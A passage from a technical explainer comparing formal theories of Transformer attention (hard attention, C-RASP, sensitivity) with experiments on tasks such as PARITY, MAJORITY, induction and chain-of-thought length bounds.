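The tests stop at length 256 and require only 90% accuracy, whereas the theorems are about perfect recognition at every length. The models may therefore not have learned a fully general solution, but the results show that the theorems are a poor guide to what soft-attention models can learn at lengths researchers can test.

Star-free theory also makes a mistake that doesn't come from hard attention. It predicts that looking up a symbol by its position is hard, because the range of possible positions grows with the input and the Transformers it describes have no position encodings. AC⁰ theory also assumes hard attention but allows position encodings, and it correctly predicts that this task is easy.

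The language models failed on MAJORITY at 128 items, as the hard-attention theories predict. But the much smaller Transformers succeeded at that length, so the architecture can't be the reason. Altabaa and colleagues suggest that tokenisation, training data and the training recipe also determine which abilities a language model acquires.

### Counting without lookup

C-RASP is a small programming language whose programs convert into softmax Transformers. A program assigns true-or-false values and whole numbers to each position. The only operation that moves information between positions counts how often some condition $B$ has been true so far:

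$$C(i) = \#\,[\,j \le i : B(j)\,]$$

A head can implement this by setting its query and key matrices to zero. All its scores are then equal, so it gives every visible position the same weight and computes the share of positions where $B$ is true. Lin and Barcelo point out that softmax and average-hard attention give identical weights when all scores are equal. A construction that uses only such heads therefore works under soft attention without a gap between scores.

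Counting is enough to check whether brackets of one type match. A string is correctly matched if it has as many closing as opening brackets and the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point from left to right. The string "())(" has two of each, but its first three symbols contain two closing brackets and only one opening bracket, so the program rejects it.

C-RASP lacks attention that depends on a match between query and key. The simplest form of the induction task needs this kind of attention, because the model has to find the most recent earlier occurrence of the current symbol and return the symbol that followed it. In "c a b d a", the current symbol is the final a, and the answer is b, which followed the earlier a. Researchers have found attention heads that do this in language models of many sizes.

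Altabaa and colleagues prove that no C-RASP program solves the induction task at all lengths. Their small Transformers learned it, and 5 of the 27 combinations of model size and position encoding produced a model that still worked at size 256. Relative position encodings, which represent the distance between two positions, worked for this task. The success doesn't contradict the theorem, because trained models can use these encodings and basic C-RASP has no equivalent of them.

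C-RASP can do some lookups only with a very large program. Suppose a model has to retrieve one of $2^m$ stored items by its key. One softmax head can do this with vectors of $m+2$ numbers, but the number of counts in a C-RASP program has to grow at least in proportion to $2^m/m$. For about a million items ($m = 20$), the vectors need 22 numbers, while $2^m/m$ is about 52,000. Altabaa and colleagues also trained Transformers from scratch with uniform averaging in every head, and these generalised substantially worse to longer inputs on many tasks.

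Trained Transformers both look up and average. Of these two operations, unique hard attention can do only lookup and C-RASP only averaging, so Altabaa and colleagues conclude that a faithful model of attention has to be both soft and dependent on content.

### Constructions that training doesn't find

A harder version of the induction task also tests whether trained Transformers can do what hard attention can. It repeats the lookup, starting each time from where the last one ended. Hard attention can do this for any fixed number of lookups, so star-free and AC⁰ theory predict that two or three are still easy. The trained four-layer models solved two lookups only at size 8 and never solved three, although a known construction needs just three layers for either.

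Training can also find a solution that works at one length and not at others. Altabaa and colleagues trained models separately at each size to match brackets nested up to four deep. The models learned the task, but those trained on short strings didn't generalise reliably to longer ones. Star-free theory shows that one hard-attention Transformer can handle every length, but not whether gradient descent will find that solution or one that fits only the training lengths.

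In one case, models failed to learn whether a graph contains a given connection when only the final answer had a label. Altabaa and colleagues then put the question first and labelled every connection in the list according to whether it was the one in question. With these changes, the models learned the task at every size except 128, where the best run reached 87%. The architecture could therefore represent a solution, and the original failure came from training.

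### What the agreement counts measure

Star-free theory made 15 correct predictions out of 19, but this is weaker support for hard attention than it seems because most of the outcomes were failures. Predicting that every task would be hard would have been right 11 times. The same strategy would have matched star-free theory on longer inputs, with 10 out of 16 correct, and beaten every theory on the language models, with 15 out of 17, because those models succeeded on only two tasks.

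In the first test, star-free theory was right about 6 of the 8 tasks the models learned and 9 of the 11 they didn't, so its accuracy didn't come only from predicting failure. TC⁰ theory was right about all 8 learned tasks but only 2 of the other 11, because it predicts that nearly every task is easy.

The totals also depend on how the researchers divided up the tasks. Induction with one, two and three lookups counts as three tasks, and star-free theory makes the same prediction for all of them, which is right for one and wrong for two. Leaving out the version with three lookups would raise its score from 15 out of 19 to 15 out of 18. Using the result with the extra labels for the graph task would lower star-free theory from 15 to 14 and C-RASP from 16 to 15, and raise AC⁰ theory from 12 to 13.

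A theory can also predict a failure correctly but for the wrong reason. Star-free theory predicts that binary addition is hard because no machine with a fixed number of states can check it. In the experiments, accuracy on long numbers varied widely between runs and improved with more data, so Altabaa and colleagues attribute the failure to learning. They draw the same conclusion about PARITY, where the evidence is stronger.

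### PARITY: the right prediction for the wrong reason

Hard attention can't recognise PARITY, and the trained Transformers failed at it too. This is weak evidence for the theory, because the models failed even on strings of 8 bits. With the largest training set, their accuracy on examples they had trained on was only 49.7% to 59.1%, where guessing gives about 50%.

The hard-attention theorem can't explain a failure at this length, because it rules out only Transformers that work for all lengths. There are only 256 strings of 8 bits, so the models didn't need a general rule. Soft attention can also compute PARITY at every length, as the constructions described earlier show.

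*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* proves that no one-layer softmax Transformer can compute PARITY, even with unlimited precision and position encodings that depend on the input length. In one layer, each number a head outputs is a ratio of two sums, and each bit contributes separately to both. The final decision then reduces to a fixed number of polynomial inequalities, and functions of this kind can't depend strongly enough on every bit to compute PARITY. Two layers are enough, and Altabaa and colleagues used four, so this limit doesn't apply to their model.

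### The sensitivity account

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, attribute the difficulty to how solutions are arranged in parameter space. Their central quantity is average sensitivity, the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped, averaged over all strings of a given length.

In a 3-bit string, flipping any bit changes PARITY, so its average sensitivity is 3. No single flip changes MAJORITY for 000 or 111, but two of the three flips change it for each of the other six strings, so its average sensitivity is 12/8, or 1.5. For 101-bit strings, the average sensitivity is 101 for PARITY but only about 8 for MAJORITY, because most strings aren't close to a tie.

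Attention tends to make the effect of each bit smaller as the string gets longer. A Transformer therefore has to amplify a tiny difference to give opposite answers to two long strings that differ in one bit. It can do this with large parameters or with layer normalisation, which enlarges small differences when it divides a vector by a standard deviation close to zero. Hahn and Rofin prove that, for PARITY, either the parameters or the amplification from layer normalisation must grow with the length of the string. For MAJORITY, they find no such requirement on average.

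Strong amplification makes the solution fragile. If the entries of a vector have a standard deviation of 0.001, normalisation multiplies their differences by about 1,000. If a small change to the parameters raises the standard deviation to 0.01, normalisation multiplies them by only about 100, and a bit that used to change the answer may no longer do so.

To measure this fragility, Hahn and Rofin add a random change $\Delta$ of size $\rho$ to the parameters $\theta$ and calculate the average squared change in the output $T$:

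$$L_{\rho,n} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\lVert\Delta\rVert=\rho}\big(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x) - T_\theta(x)\big)^2$$

They prove that, for a sufficiently wide network whose outputs are always 1 or −1, even a tiny change to the parameters makes this quantity at least about the average sensitivity divided by $n$ on very long strings. This ratio is 1 for PARITY, which is as large as the error of a model that outputs 0 for every string. For MAJORITY, the ratio shrinks towards zero as strings get longer, so the theorem sets no meaningful limit.

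Parameter settings that let a Transformer compute PARITY on long strings are therefore surrounded by settings that don't. Gradient descent relies on nearby settings being slightly better or worse, so it should have trouble finding such an isolated solution. Such a solution should also generalise poorly to longer strings, because a small deviation from the exact solution affects the output more as the length grows.

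### Evidence for the sensitivity account

Hahn and Rofin trained Transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, ten times for each task and length. They measured sharpness, or how much small changes to the parameters alter the output. In the runs that succeeded, sharpness rose steadily with length for PARITY, but for MAJORITY and two easier tasks it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit PARITY, sharpness rose steeply just as the loss fell to zero.

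These runs also show that Transformers can learn PARITY at moderate lengths, so the failure at 8 bits in Altabaa and colleagues' experiments must depend partly on how they trained their models. They used causal attention, in which positions can't attend to later ones, while Hahn and Rofin let every position attend to all others. The two groups also used different position encodings and loss functions.

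Sensitivity also explains why writing out intermediate steps helps. If a model writes the parity of the string so far after each bit, each new answer depends only on the previous answer and one more bit. Sharpness stayed low in this version of the task, even at lengths of around 300.

The theory has important gaps. The theorem holds for very long strings but gives no minimum length. It covers Transformers without causal masking, while most language models use causal masking. It describes the solutions and not the path that gradient descent takes, so it supports the claim that isolated solutions are hard to find but doesn't prove it. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) looks at another possible source of sharpness. A feed-forward network that converts a count into "odd" or "even" has to approximate a function that switches between high and low each time the count increases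 by one, which requires high curvature.

The comparison of the seven theories gives the sensitivity account only limited support. Of the nine tasks, the account predicts only PARITY to be hard, and it was developed to explain PARITY. It doesn't explain the failures on binary addition or on combining several looked-up bits, since both tasks have low sensitivity. But it does explain why MAJORITY and PARITY turn out differently in training, while the hard-attention theories predict failure on both.

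### Lower bounds on chain-of-thought length

Researchers still use unique hard attention for good reasons. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines how many intermediate tokens a model must write to solve a problem. Hahn and Rofin are coauthors. The paper uses unique hard attention because strong methods exist for proving what it can't do, and because interpretability studies show that language models rely heavily on heads that focus on a few positions. Two of the five studies cited for the second reason are the 2019 ones that Hahn used for the original argument. Another is about induction heads, which are a better example of lookup that resembles hard attention.

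Their main theorem extends Hahn's method of fixing some input symbols so that attention heads can't read the rest. The proof has three steps:

1. Fix a small share of the input so that each vector computed from it depends on at most $c$ of the remaining symbols.
2. With $H$ heads in each of $L$ layers, fix up to $c \cdot H \cdot L$ more symbols for each token of the chain of thought. This determines every token the model writes, including the answer.
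3. If the chain of thought is much shorter than the input, most input symbols are still free, yet they can no longer affect the answer.

Suppose $c \cdot H \cdot L$ is 1,000 and the model writes 1,000 tokens. The second step then fixes at most a million symbols, which is 1% of an input of 100 million. This is a contradiction for PARITY, because flipping any free bit changes the answer. The chain of thought must therefore grow at least in proportion to the input.

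Amiri and colleagues prove similar bounds for three other problems and compare them with trained softmax Transformers. $N$ is the number of bits, digits or numbers in the input.

| Task | Chain of thought needed under unique hard attention | Result with a full chain of thought | Result with a shorter one or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | Proportional to $N$ | Success at lengths up to 500 | Success only if the model writes at least about every third running parity |
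| Multiplication | At least proportional to $N$ | Success at all tested lengths, with a chain proportional to $N \log N$ | Without one, failure to generalise |
| Median | Proportional to $N$ | Success at all tested lengths | Some failures when the model leaves out steps |
| Paths in a graph with $E$ connections and $V$ nodes | Proportional to $E \log V$ | Perfect accuracy | Without one, chance level except on very small graphs |

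DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini also wrote chains of thought whose length grew at least in proportion to the input length on PARITY and multiplication. Filler tokens were much less useful than real intermediate steps. Under unique hard attention, solving PARITY with filler alone would take a number of tokens that grows faster than any fixed power of the input length, and in the experiments filler didn't help models learn longer strings.

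The experiments agree with the bounds but don't show that the bounds explain the results. A chain of thought that records every tenth parity still grows in proportion to the input, so the theorem allows it, but the trained models failed well before that point. Sensitivity is a better explanation, because a model that skips more steps has to combine more bits at once.

The bound for PARITY does not hold for what soft attention can express, since a softmax Transformer can compute PARITY with no intermediate tokens. The theorem would also require a long chain of thought for MAJORITY, another task to which Hahn's method applies, but small Transformers learned MAJORITY without intermediate steps.

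The bounds match practice on the four tasks in the table because Amiri and colleagues chose tasks with high average sensitivity, which are hard to learn without intermediate steps for a separate reason. Their evidence that heads focus on a few positions supports describing those heads as hard attention, but it doesn't rule out averaging in the rest of the network. They acknowledge that other models of attention might allow much shorter chains of thought, and leave open whether Transformers could learn such chains in practice.
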